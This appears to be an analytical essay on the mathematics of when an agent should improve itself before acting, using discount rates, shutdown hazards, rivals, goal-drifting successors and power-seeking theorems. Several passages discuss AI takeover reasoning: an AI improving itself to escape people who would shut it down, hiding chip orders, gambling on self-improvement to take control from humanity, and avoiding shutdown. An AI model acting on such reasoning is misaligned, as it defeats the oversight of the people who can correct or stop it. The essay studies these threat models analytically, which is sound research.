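John Maxwell's *The Math of When to Self-Improve*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same idea to people. It considers an independent developer who can either write software to sell or build better tools. Maxwell suggests that developers treat themselves as an asset that brings in income, like a website. To someone who is indifferent between $1.00 now and $1.05 in a year, a website that earns $2,000 a year is worth about $41,000, the yearly income divided by the discount rate. Skill has a value of the same kind. If the developer could earn *f* a year by working full time, that ability is worth *f*/*r*, and an activity that raises it at the rate *g* creates value at the rate *f* × *g*/*r*. Adding the income *p* that the activity brings in meanwhile gives

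*p* + *f* × *g*/*r*.

Here *g* and *r* are continuous rates, while in the post both are yearly factors, such as 1.5 for 50% growth. The formula allows for learning on the job, since paid work can have its own *g*. Suppose building tools raises a developer's ability by 20% a year and writing software raises it by 10%. At a discount rate of 5%, a year of building tools is worth 4 years' income and a year of writing software is worth 3, so the developer should build tools. At 15%, the figures are 1.33 and 1.67, so the developer should write software.

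The second answer is wrong if the developer will go on learning at 10% a year, because dividing *f* by *r* values the ability as if it would never grow again. With growth on the job, the ability is worth *f*/(*r* − 0.10), or 20 years' income at a discount rate of 15%. Building tools then creates 4 years' income and writing software creates 3, so building tools is better. This agrees with the hurdle, because the 20% growth from building tools is more than the 15% discount rate.

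Some commenters object that the model is too simple. One points out that it assumes, among other things, that programmers are immortal and never change career. Maxwell answers that the discount rate should already include the chance of dying each year. Another commenter ends the career after *z* years, which multiplies the value of skill by 1 − *e*^(−*rz*). With 20 years left, this correction removes almost 40% of the value at a discount rate of 5% a year but only 6% at 15%, and Maxwell suspects that it looked unimportant to him because his own rate was high. For a choice between pure improvement and pure work, the corrected formula is the deadline rule above.

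Another critic objects that nobody knows what self-improvement is worth and that it may change what a person values, calling the inputs "so ill-defined as to render formalizing it of no practical value". Another reply accepts the mathematics but points out that property developers in the United States, Ireland and Spain used the same reasoning to justify borrowing for houses that nobody then needed. Halving the interest rate roughly doubles how far ahead a project's results matter, and people know least about those distant years. According to this reply, most companies expect improvements to pay for themselves within three to five years, whatever the interest rate. This is a required return of 20–33% a year, mostly because of uncertainty.

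Maxwell replies that the developer needs only an expected rate of improvement. That answers the complaint that growth is not smooth, but it doesn't help someone who can't estimate the expected rate. This matters more when the case is close. The archive program's discount rate could be 5% an hour instead of 1% and training would still be worthwhile, so a rough guess is enough. But an agent that can't tell whether its discount rate is 1% or 3% a day can't tell whether to take the 25% upgrade.

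Maxwell also admits that the model leaves out temporary gains, such as a good idea for a project, which helps only until the project ends. A gain that wears off must return more than *r* plus the rate at which it wears off. When he wrote the post, Maxwell thought time spent purely on self-improvement was generally worthwhile. By the time of the discussion, many months later, he thought it generally was not, and recommended experiments of a day or a week that take few productive hours.

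### When the discount rate drops out

If an agent gets its whole reward when it finishes one job, the size of its discount rate *r* may not matter. A reward received at time *C* is worth *e*^(−*rC*) times its full value. For any positive *r*, that number is largest when *C* is smallest, so patient and impatient agents both choose the fastest plan.

For the 600-page register (60 hours without training, 40 with it), finishing at a discount rate of 1% an hour is worth 0.67 of the full reward with training and 0.55 without. At 20% an hour both figures are tiny, but the one with training is about 55 times as large. At that rate, the program would refuse the same training if it earned something for every page, but here it has no early reward to lose. The undiscounted threshold of 30 hours still applies, so the program should not train for the 250-page register at any discount rate.

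This result depends on knowing how long the job will take. Suppose the register has either 100 pages or 1,100, with equal chances. Starting at once takes 10 or 110 hours, an average of 60. Training first takes about 23 or 57, an average of 40, so a patient agent should still train first. At a discount rate of 1% an hour, the expected reward is 0.68 with training and 0.62 without, but at 5% it is 0.19 with training and 0.31 without. Starting at once becomes the better choice at just over 2% an hour. An impatient agent gives most of its weight to the chance that the job is short, and training wastes time on a short job.

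The program can do better than either plan by transcribing first and training only if it hasn't finished after 10 hours, when it will know that 1,000 pages remain. The job then takes either 10 hours or about 63, and the expected reward is 0.72 at a discount rate of 1% and 0.32 at 5%. The rule of improving before acting can therefore fail when the length of a job is unknown, because the agent learns from a first attempt whether it needs to improve.

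### The risk of being stopped

An operator may switch an agent off, a newer system may replace it, or the archive may close without notice. If this happens with the same probability in every hour, the hazard rate *h*, the agent is still working after *t* hours with probability *e*^(−*ht*). An agent that aims only to transcribe as many pages as possible should multiply the output of each later hour by that probability. This has the same effect as a discount rate of *h*, so an agent that also discounts at a rate *r* should use *r* + *h* in place of *r*. The archive program would accept training at a discount rate of 2% an hour alone, or at a hazard rate of 4% an hour alone. Together they make 6%, which is above its limit of 5.5%, so it should start transcribing without training first.

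A constant risk of being stopped can favor training first even when a fixed deadline at the same average time favors starting at once. If the archive will certainly close in 25 hours, the program transcribes 250 pages by starting at once and 150 by training first. If the archive may close at any time, with a hazard of 4% an hour, it also stays open for 25 hours on average. Starting at once still yields 250 pages on average, but training first yields about 337. A program that trains first has a 55% chance of transcribing nothing, because the archive may close before training ends, but its greater speed lets it transcribe many more pages if the archive stays open for days. An agent that wanted to avoid the risk of ending with nothing might still start at once.

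A constant hazard doesn't change the choice if the agent has a single job of known length. Its chance of finishing is *e*^(−*hC*), so it should again take the quickest plan. This holds only if the risk is the same throughout. If the 600-page program faces a hazard of 1% an hour while it transcribes, it should skip training if the hazard during training exceeds 2% an hour.

For an agent with an accumulating goal, the general case has three hazards: *h*0 if it acts at once, *h*1 while it improves itself, and *h*2 after the improvement. Acting at once is worth 1/(*r* + *h*0). Improving first is worth *m*/(*r* + *h*2), multiplied by *e*^(−(*r*+*h*1)*d*) for the delay and the risk of not getting through it. Improving is better when

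*m* × *e*^(−(*r*+*h*1)*d*) × (*r* + *h*0)/(*r* + *h*2) > 1.

The table gives the left-hand side for an improvement that takes a year, with no discounting. A hazard of 0.2 a year means an 18% chance that the agent stops within the year, and 0.8 means a 55% chance.

| Case | *h*0 | *h*1 | *h*2 | *m* | Value of improving, relative to acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk throughout | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.64 |
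| More risk while improving | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| More risk after improving | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Less risk after improving | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3.27 |
| Less risk afterwards, no gain in output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.64 |

When *h*0 and *h*2 are equal, improving first is better only if the agent's chance of surviving the improvement is greater than 1/*m*. An agent that would double its output needs a better than even chance, which means a hazard below about 0.69. Operators can therefore change the answer by watching for self-improvement and intervening, without changing the agent's goals or patience. Closely supervising improved systems also makes improving first less attractive, because it raises *h*2.

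In the last row, improving won't make the agent work faster, but the agent still has a reason to do it because it will be harder to stop. Turchin lists this among the situations that could start self-improvement, since an AI that expects people to shut it down before it reaches its goal needs to become more capable quickly so that it can escape. The reason is weaker for an impatient agent. At a discount rate of 50% a year, the value in the last row falls from 1.64 to 0.58, because the agent cares little about the later years it would gain.

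Turchin's discussion of computer chips suggests what *h*1 might include. He estimates that specialised chips take at least a month to make, and notes that an AI hiding from people might give itself away by ordering many of them. He also guesses that such chips would multiply its power 100 to 1,000 times. At a gain of 100, the agent needs only a 1% chance of getting through to break even, so the danger of discovery would hardly deter it. This conclusion depends almost entirely on Turchin's figures, which he calls "guestimates".

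### Rivals and closing opportunities

A rival can affect the choice just as a deadline or a hazard can. If the archive will pay only the first program to finish the 250-page register, and a rival will finish in 26 hours, the archive program should start at once, because it will take 25 hours without training and 28 with it. If the job is the 600-page register and the rival needs 50 hours, the program can win only by training first. If the program doesn't know when the rival will finish, and the chance is the same in every hour, it should choose the quicker plan.

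Turchin suggests that an AI competing with a rival that does not improve itself may prefer only a little improvement, because that takes less time and is more predictable. The examples support this only for short jobs. For a long job, improvement may be the quickest way to finish, and pressure from a rival does not make a long period of improvement less attractive. Elsewhere in the paper, Turchin expects young AIs to favour radical changes to their own design because they urgently need an advantage over their makers and other AIs, but he adds that an AI with very little time may have to postpone such changes.

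Opportunities can also shrink while an agent prepares. Bostrom describes an agent that starts late and finds that competitors have taken all the resources within reach. If the available work shrinks at a steady 3% a month, the agent should add 3 percentage points to its monthly discount rate.

But rivals also make ability more valuable, as in Bostrom's case of an agent that could become the first superintelligence. Its advantage would include both a high *m* and a low *h*2, since a winner no longer risks being overtaken. Suppose improvement takes three years, with a hazard of 0.2 a year that a rival gets there first, and the winner faces no hazard afterward. Even if improving did not raise the agent's yearly output, it would be worth about 11 times as much as acting at a discount rate of 1% a year. At 50% a year, it would be worth only 0.17 times as much, so Bostrom's case requires the agent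 to be patient as well as ambitious.

Bostrom warns that when powerful agents may have rivals, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways that nobody fully understands. He also notes that an agent without rivals lacks some reasons to develop technology, such as winning an arms race.

The analysis so far assumes that the agent can measure its success by the amount it produces. Turchin considers an AI with an all-or-nothing aim, to take control from humanity, and gives an inequality for when it would not first improve itself extensively. Let *p*1 be its chance of success without improvement, *p*2 its chance after improvement, and *p*3 the chance that the improvement does not destroy it. If it is neutral about risk, it will not improve itself when

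*p*1 > *p*2 × *p*3.

The danger in *p*3 comes from how a program changes itself. If it rewrites the code it is running, it may crash. If it instead changes a copy and runs that, there are two AIs, and either may refuse to let the other switch it off.

The inequality doesn't include time, but it has the same structure as the hazard formula without discounting. The ratio *p*2/*p*1 corresponds to *m*, and *p*3 is the chance of surviving the delay. Output can grow a hundredfold, but *p*2 cannot exceed 1, so the gain factor *p*2/*p*1 cannot exceed 1/*p*1. An AI with an 80% chance of success as it is should not accept more than a 20% risk of destroying itself, even if success would be certain afterward. An AI with a 5% chance might accept a 90% risk. By this reasoning, the AIs least likely to succeed as they are have the most reason to gamble on improving themselves.

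Turchin refers to Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) for a more detailed version. Shulman compares what an AI can expect from cooperating with people with what it can expect from aggression, which may fail. Turchin's inequality omits cooperation. If cooperation is certain to give an AI half of what it wants, the AI will reject aggression with a 30% chance of success now, and also with a 40% chance after improving itself. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and from successful aggression.

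### A successor with other goals

Even if an agent survives improving itself, the result may be worse by the standard of its original goals. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would have the same reason as people to fear a more capable system, because the improved version may not share its goals. He imagines an AI that people trained to make paperclips but that came to value bending metal, because bending earned it rewards. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient. The designers would see the successor as a great improvement, but to the first AI it produces nothing of value and competes for the metal.

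This enters the calculation as a lower gain factor. Let *k* be the probability the agent assigns to its successor sharing its goals. If a successor with other goals is worth nothing to it, the expected gain is *k* × *m*, and the agent should improve only when

*k* × *m* × *e*^(−*rd*) > 1.

When the delay is negligible, an upgrade that raises output by 25% requires *k* above 80%, one that triples output requires *k* above a third, and one that multiplies it by ten requires *k* above 10%. If a hostile successor does as much harm, by the agent's measure, as the agent would have done good, the threshold rises to 50% for a tripling and 18% for a tenfold gain. Salib's conclusion therefore holds only if the gain is modest, *k* is low or the successor is very harmful; the mere possibility that goals will change is not enough.

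Salib gives no figure for *k*, but he argues that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as for people. An AI could copy the reward that its designers wrote for it, but the goals it actually learned would be spread across billions of parameters that it cannot read. Even exact copies might become competitors if the AI's goal refers to the AI itself, such as maximising the amount of metal that this particular AI bends. Salib thinks such goals are likely because designers usually reward a system for its own results.

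He thinks faster hardware is less risky because it might not change the AI's goals, though he doesn't rule out that it would. But getting such hardware takes many actions in the world, perhaps including building a semiconductor factory, so people would be more likely to notice. In the formula, faster hardware raises *k* but also raises *h*1.

An agent that improves in many steps risks changing its goals at each one. A series of upgrades that each add 10% to output and carry a 10% chance of changing the agent's goals is not worth starting, because each upgrade multiplies expected value by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. With continuous improvement, the hazard of losing the agent's goals adds to the threshold that *g* must exceed, just as the hazard of being destroyed during improvement does.

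An agent may also be able to raise *k* by taking longer. Suppose the archive program has a 60% chance of keeping its goals through training, and 40 hours of extra checks would raise this to 95%. At a discount rate of 1% an hour, training with the checks is worth 1.56 times as much as acting at once, and training without them is worth 1.47 times as much. At 2% an hour, the figures are 0.86 and 1.21, so the program should train without the checks. At some discount rates, then, a more impatient agent still improves itself, but less carefully.

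Salib expects AIs to choose the patient course, and predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability until they have solved alignment, at least if the AIs get to decide. The prediction depends on AIs acquiring three abilities in this order: recognising the risk, improving themselves, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks this order is the most likely, because a system that understands AI well enough to improve itself probably understands the risk, while alignment requires both understanding the risk and removing it. An AI that could improve itself before it recognised the risk would behave as if *k* were 1, and would stop only once it recognised the risk.

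Competition weakens an agent's case for holding off on self-improvement. Take an improvement that lasts a year and would triple an agent's output, with *k* = 0.3 and no discounting. If the agent faces a hazard of 0.2 a year throughout, improving is worth 0.74 times as much as acting, so the agent should not improve itself. If other agents are improving themselves, the hazard may double to 0.4 until the agent has improved, and improving is then worth 1.21 times as much as acting. Each agent may therefore have a reason to take a risk that they would all prefer nobody took. Salib thinks this problem may be why people keep making AI more capable despite the dangers. He replies that recent work in algorithmic game theory suggests AIs could cooperate to solve such problems more easily than people can.

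## At which discount rates most goals favour improving first

The formulas so far give the discount rate at which an agent with a particular goal should stop improving and act. Omohundro and Bostrom made the broader claim that self-improvement serves most goals. One way to test this is to keep the agent's situation the same, vary its goal, and count the goals for which improving first is the better plan. The count depends on the discount factor γ, so an upgrade that suits most goals when the agent is patient may suit almost none when it is impatient.

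### Six collections and an unknown goal

Suppose the archive program can already read two collections of registers, and training would let it read four others. Once it starts work, it will stay with one collection forever. Its goal gives each collection a value, which the program receives for every step it spends there. It receives nothing while training. To represent complete ignorance of the goal, we draw the six values independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely.

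Let *A* be the value of the best collection the program can read now, and *B* the value of the best one that training would open. Acting at once is worth *A*/(1−γ). Training for *n* steps first is worth γ^*n* × *B*/(1−γ), so the program should train if

γ^*n* × *B* > *A*.

This is the earlier rule for a single upgrade, with *B*/*A* as the gain factor. That factor now varies by goal, and training is the better plan for goals whose gain factor exceeds 1/γ^*n*.

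The share of such goals follows in two steps. Because the values are spread evenly, the chance that one readable collection is worth less than γ^*n* × *B* is γ^*n* × *B* itself. With *a* readable collections, the chance that all of them are worth less is (γ^*n* × *B*)^*a*. Averaging this over the possible values of *B*, the best of *b* new collections, gives

share of goals that favour improving = γ^(*na*) × *b*/(*a* + *b*).

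With two readable collections and four new ones, the fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) is two-thirds. If training takes one step, improving first is better for more than half of all goals only when γ is above about 0.87, an effective horizon of about 7.5 steps. If training takes five steps, γ must be above about 0.97, an effective horizon of about 35 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Training takes 1 step | Training takes 5 steps | Training takes 20 steps |
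|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 17% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 43% | 7% | under 1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 54% | 23% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 60% | 40% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 65% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 67% | 66% | 64% |

In this example, most goals favour improving first when the delay is shorter than about a seventh of the effective horizon. The share of goals that favour it never rises above two-thirds, because for a third of goals the best collection is one the program can already read. These results are the same whether or not the program can still read the first two collections after training, since a program that prefers one of them has no reason to wait.

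Even if training opens a hundred new collections instead of four, most goals favour a one-step delay only when γ is at least about 0.71, because no collection is worth more than 1 and the better of the two readable ones is already worth two-thirds on average. An agent that can already read more collections needs more patience, because training typically gains it less. With ten readable collections and twenty new ones, the best readable collection is worth 0.91 on average and the best new one 0.95. A patient agent again favours training for two-thirds of goals, but a one-step delay requires a γ of 0.97 instead of 0.87 for most goals to favour it.

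The example assumes that the upgrade gives the agent more options than it has now. An agent that gives up general skills to specialise might go from four options to two new ones, and then improving first suits at most a third of goals, however patient the agent is. If an upgrade only makes the agent faster, and multiplies output by the same *m* for every accumulating goal, all those goals favour it when γ^*n* exceeds 1/*m*, and none do below that.

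The result also depends on the assumption that values are evenly spread. If most collections are nearly worthless and a few are very valuable, the gain factors are larger. Raising each evenly drawn value to the fifth power models this case and lowers the exponent in the formula from *na* to *na*/5. Five steps of training then require a γ of only 0.87, the same as one step required before.

### Counting goals without assuming how they are spread

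*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents the first formal theory of what optimal agents tend to do across many goals, and it avoids choosing a spread of values. The theory uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. This has a finite set of states, and in each state the agent picks an action that leads to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Turner and colleagues fixed the states and actions, left the rewards open, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

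They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For each goal, one works out the largest discounted total the agent could obtain from its present state, *V*\*. One then subtracts the reward for the present state, *R*, over which the agent has no control, and averages over goals:

power = (1−γ)/γ × average of (*V*\* − *R*).

The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. An agent about to choose between the two readable collections has a power of 2/3, and one about to choose among the four new ones has a power of 4/5.

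"Most" is defined by rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whichever function one starts from, at least as many rearrangements favour it over the alternative as the reverse. For example, if a goal values only one of the six collections, there are six ways to choose which one, and four of them favour training. This method makes no assumption about the size or distribution of the rewards. However, it counts every rearrangement equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others.

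### What holds at every γ and what holds near 1

Turner and colleagues prove some of their results for every γ from 0 to 1. These results require that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that, after swapping some state labels, every course the agent could take after the second action is also available after the first, with the same timing. The first action then leads to at least as much power for most reward functions. It is also optimal for at least as many goals if the agent can reach the states in question only by choosing one of the two actions now.

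An upgrade that delays the agent's work fails this test because relabelling changes which states give reward but not when the agent reaches them. If the program took as long to start work as to train, perhaps because it had to fetch the registers, the four new collections would contain a copy of the two old ones. Most goals would then favour training at every γ. The formula gives the same result, since *n* is the extra delay and would be zero.

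The results that cover a wider range of environments apply at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. Temporary rewards don't affect that average, so only the long-run outcomes the agent can reach matter, and most reward functions favour the larger set of them. Shutdown leaves the agent with only one such outcome, so these agents tend to avoid it. The same reasoning favours any upgrade that opens more long-run outcomes than it closes, however long the upgrade takes. The theorem therefore supports self-improvement most broadly in the one case where delay doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

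Turner and colleagues extend this below γ = 1 by showing that power changes continuously with γ. An action that gains strictly more power than another at γ = 1 therefore still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left the matching result about optimal actions to later work. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that when goals are continuously distributed, the share for which a given course of action is optimal also changes continuously with γ. A clear majority at γ = 1 therefore persists for some distance below it, and that distance depends on the length of the delay. In the example of the six collections, the majority persists down to γ = 0.87 when training takes one step, but only down to 0.993 when it takes twenty.

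Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, removed the penalty for delay in another way, by having their agent value a history only by its final state. The agent therefore loses nothing by spending a long time gathering resources first. It takes resources from the regions of a universe and uses them to act in other regions. They prove that it will strip a region it does not care about if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses and those resources let it do better elsewhere.

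They admit that their model can represent intelligence enhancement only crudely, for example with an agent that can act once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources. In the model, such an agent has little reason to speed up. If it has unlimited turns and the regions don't change while it waits, it can reach the same final state at either pace.

### Short-term and long-term power

Because power depends on γ, the action that gains the most power can also change with γ. In an appendix to his thesis, Turner suggests that greedier optimal agents might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power. He does not prove this in general, but he does prove what power amounts to at the two extremes. Suppose each action has only one possible result and rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. At γ = 0, the most powerful next state is the one from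 which the agent can reach the most states in a single step. At γ = 1, if an agent can stay where it is, no move gives it more power than staying, because everything it could ever reach already counts toward its power.

By this measure, a perfectly patient program that can train at any time already has the power that training would bring. It would train in order to use that power. A less patient program gains power by training, because training brings the new collections closer.

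Turner and colleagues come closer to self-improvement in an appendix on agents that do not know the best way to act. Their example has five final states, with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that acts at random gets an average reward, while one that knows how to reach three or all five of the states can choose the best of those. Power is 0.5 for the random agent, 0.75 for the agent that knows three states and 0.83 for the one that knows all five. Turner and colleagues conclude that limited agents gain power by improving their own decisions. Their measure of power does not include the time an agent spends learning.

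An action that leads to more power can also be the wrong choice for most goals. In another of their examples, one action gives access to three places to settle, and the other gives access to only two of those three. The first leads to more power at γ = 1 (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of goals. This happens because power is an average, which a few large gains can raise, while the share of goals counts each goal once. With the six collections and one step of training, the average value of training exceeds that of starting at once when γ is above 0.83, but most goals favour training only when γ is above 0.87. Between those values, a minority of goals gain a great deal from the upgrade while most lose a little.

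The best choice depends on γ for only some goals. Turner shows that in an environment without chance, the agent's best choice can change with γ only if it might have to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. A goal that rewards a single state never presents this choice, because the quickest route to that state is best at every γ above zero. The same was true of the single job of known length. This also explains why four of the six goals that value only one collection favour training no matter how long it takes. When the environment involves chance, the best choice can change with γ even for a single-state goal, as it can for a job of unknown length.

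Turner also proves that at γ = 0, in a deterministic environment, every action is equally likely to be optimal if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. But in the example of the six collections, no goal favours training at γ = 0. The results differ because Turner's agent may receive a reward for any state, including the one where it trains. If a single step of training also had a random value between 0 and 1, a third of goals would favour training at γ = 0, and more than half would favour it once γ exceeded 0.64, instead of 0.87. An agent that stops pursuing its goal while it trains receives nothing for that step, so 0.87 is the relevant threshold. Counts that treat every state alike tend to overstate how often an impatient agent should improve itself.

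### Whether the count predicts what an agent will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's claim combines two separate claims, that certain things would help with a wide range of goals and that a wide range of agents would pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may likewise refuse a useful upgrade.

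Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. The usefulness of that much power is weak evidence that an agent will pursue it. Usefulness is stronger evidence for an upgrade that harms nothing else the agent values, such as learning to read an old script. Even then, the agent may put off the upgrade because it takes time, if one of its other goals is to finish today's work today.

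Thorstad also argues that the theorems show less than people claim. They cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues describe the further step to seizing resources as a conjecture. They use "power" to mean only an ability to achieve goals, which an agent that wants to save whales would want too. This objection matters less for self-improvement, which is about the ability to achieve goals.

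His objections to the counting itself apply more directly. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep. Counting states would then suggest that most agents will go there. If they would go, designers have an easy way to retire dangerous systems. If they wouldn't, because all the sheep-counting states are much alike to them, then counting states is also a poor guide to whether they would avoid shutdown.

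The same problem affects the six collections. If someone listed each of the ten boxes in the two readable collections separately, there would be 20 present options, and the formula would put the share of goals that favour training at 17% or less. The program's real choice would not have changed, since it values all the boxes in a collection alike. The two-thirds figure is meaningful only if the options differ enough for their values to be independent.

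Thorstad's last objection is that an agent maximises its own rewards, not rearrangements of them. He values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he could not easily have ended up with those values swapped. Likewise, training and careful design make some goals far more likely than others, so most rearrangements may never occur.

The best available reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to earlier criticism from Thorstad and others. Tarsney uses randomly drawn goals to express an observer's ignorance of what an agent wants, not to describe the agent's psychology. The count is therefore a starting estimate, which the observer should revise using information about the agent's training. He concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth", and he treats cognitive enhancement as one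 way to gain power.

Tarsney's version also avoids the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards. His agents have preferences over final outcomes, and any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it. If the six collections are final outcomes and four of them are available only after training, then by symmetry two-thirds of goals favour training. An agent in this framework is as likely to prefer a late result as an early one, so the length of the training matters only if it puts an outcome out of reach, for example by making the agent miss a deadline. Tarsney's reply therefore supports the claim for agents that are indifferent to time, but not for impatient ones.

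He also accepts that such results can predict only so much, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. An upgrade that makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely may well be in such a pair. Tarsney thinks the results predict more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

Other work considers only goals that an agent might plausibly have. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that an agent whose goal is consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers the objection about rearrangements, but only for shutdown, not for self-improvement. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, which weakens the link between his theorems and real systems.

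Information about agents' goals can change the share that favours training more than γ does. Suppose developers mostly build agents for jobs the agents can already do, so that for half of the agents one of the two readable collections is worth the full 1. That half never favours training, and the share falls to at most a third, even if the agents are perfectly patient. If half of the agents instead have goals that only the four new collections can serve, more than half favour training at every γ above zero.

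## Agents that keep postponing action, or keep postponing improvement

An agent whose improvement rate *g* stays above its discount rate *r* always gains by postponing action if nothing ever ends its work. With *g* at 10% a day and *r* at 5%, another two weeks of improvement doubles the value of the whole plan, whether the agent has already been improving for a month or a century. Any starting date is better than never starting, but a later one is always better still, so no date is best and the agent keeps improving without ever producing anything.

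The philosopher John Pollock posed this puzzle in 1983 with a bottle of EverBetter Wine (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). An ordinary fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but this one keeps improving forever, so when should its owner drink it?

Under a fixed deadline, an agent always produces more if it swaps a period of acting with a later period of improvement, so that the improvement comes first. Without a deadline, each swap still helps, but making infinitely many postpones all action forever. An agent that acts one day in ten forever does better than any agent that switches once from improving to acting. Its ability grows by about 9% a day, faster than the 5% discount rate, so its total value grows without limit, while every plan with a single switch has a finite value. Even this plan can be beaten, because an agent that acts one day in twenty overtakes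 it after about 160 days.

### The agent that never takes its holiday

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives an example of the same failure under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works k days in a row may then take k² days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. If it instead alternated two days of work with four of holiday, it would have only about two-thirds of its days off. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, and if its life has no end, it works forever and gets no reward.

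The example comes from a discussion of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI doesn't know the holiday rule at the start, but it would discover the rule by trial and then probably fail in the same way.

One way to define an infinite horizon is to choose an action that remains best for arbitrarily long finite lives. If an agent's improvement rate *g* is constant, this definition makes it postpone acting forever. Every agent with a long enough finite life starts by improving itself, so the immortal agent does the same today and every day after. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* conjectures that the infinite limit works when the environment meets certain mild conditions, and attributes the holiday failure to how far apart in time work and reward can lie, which is also a feature of self-improvement.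 It also suggests that the exact horizon may hardly matter if it is large enough, such as 2^(2^16) steps, a number with almost 20,000 digits. For an agent with a constant improvement rate it would matter a great deal, because the agent would spend all but the last 1/*g* steps improving itself.

An agent with a finite future can still have reason to wait for an extremely long time. If it doesn't discount and expects to work for a billion years, it should accept a delay of up to 9.9 million years to raise its output by 1%. If it instead has a single project whose value lasts for the rest of that time, it should wait up to 19.6 million years to raise the chance of success from 50% to 51%. At a discount rate of only 0.1% a year, it should wait at most about 10 years for a 1% gain in output.

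### What would make such an agent start

Falling returns are the most natural remedy, since an agent should stop improving when *g* drops to *r*. But this works only if *r* is above zero. In the holiday example, each further day of work adds proportionally less, about 2/*s* after *s* days, but the immortal agent never stops because it doesn't discount.

The discount rate also must not fall too quickly, because a fixed time scale is what makes a self-improving agent act. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, however, expresses reservations about any fixed time scale and favours discounts under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, such as weighting a reward at age *k* by *k*^(−α), with α slightly above 1. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* likewise objects that every way of damping future rewards introduces a time scale, and *Towards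 a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* calls exponential discounting "no real solution" for the same reason.

Suppose an agent weights reward on day *t* by *t*^−α, with α = 1.5, and each day of improvement adds a tenth of its original ability. Improving until day *s* and then acting is worth about (2 + 0.2*s*)/√*s*. Starting to act on day 100 is worth the same as starting on day 1, starting on day 1,000 is worth almost three times as much, and the value keeps rising without limit as the start is delayed further. With a constant discount rate of 5% a day, the same agent would stop improving after 10 days.

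A constant risk of being stopped, *h*, raises the rate that improvement must exceed from *r* to *r* + *h*, so it makes the agent act only if *r* + *h* rises above *g*. The agent with *g* = 10% and *r* = 5% keeps improving despite a 1% daily risk of being stopped. After about 460 days it has only a 1% chance of still running, yet waiting still has a higher expected value than starting. An agent that maximises expected value may therefore choose a plan that will almost certainly produce nothing.

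If the agent learns about the risk from experience, the remedy may weaken over time. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that AIXI becomes certain, in the limit, that it will not die given the actions it takes. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, because it never tries them. An agent that spends every day improving itself could grow confident that improving is safe while still believing that acting is dangerous. The proof depends on how AIXI weights its hypotheses, so it doesn't cover all learning agents.

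Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. If an agent considers every daily hazard from 0 to 100% equally likely, its chance of surviving *n* days is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 1% for 100 days and 0.1% for 1,000. With a known constant hazard that gave the same 1% chance of surviving 100 days, the chance of surviving 1,000 days would be about 1 in 10^20. Because the uncertain agent's chance of survival falls so slowly, any constant improvement rate above *r* eventually outpaces the decline.

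Another remedy is to cap how much any outcome can be worth. Suppose an agent values a plan at *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the plan's total as a multiple of what acting at once would yield. Acting at once is worth 0.5, and nothing is worth more than 1. At *g* = 10% and *r* = 5%, the agent reaches 0.99 after 92 days of improvement. An agent that maximizes this value still never starts, because another day of improvement always adds something. But if there is even a 0.1% chance each day that something stops the agent before it starts to act, it should start after about 78 days. An agent with no cap on its values would keep postponing despite the same risk.

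*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also finds that judging plans by their average reward per step over an endless future doesn't solve the problem, because temporary losses don't affect that average. If there is a ceiling on ability, the agent is indifferent between reaching it in a year and reaching it in a million years. If there is no ceiling, a later start always gives a higher average, so the agent again keeps postponing action.

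### Choosing a date and keeping to it
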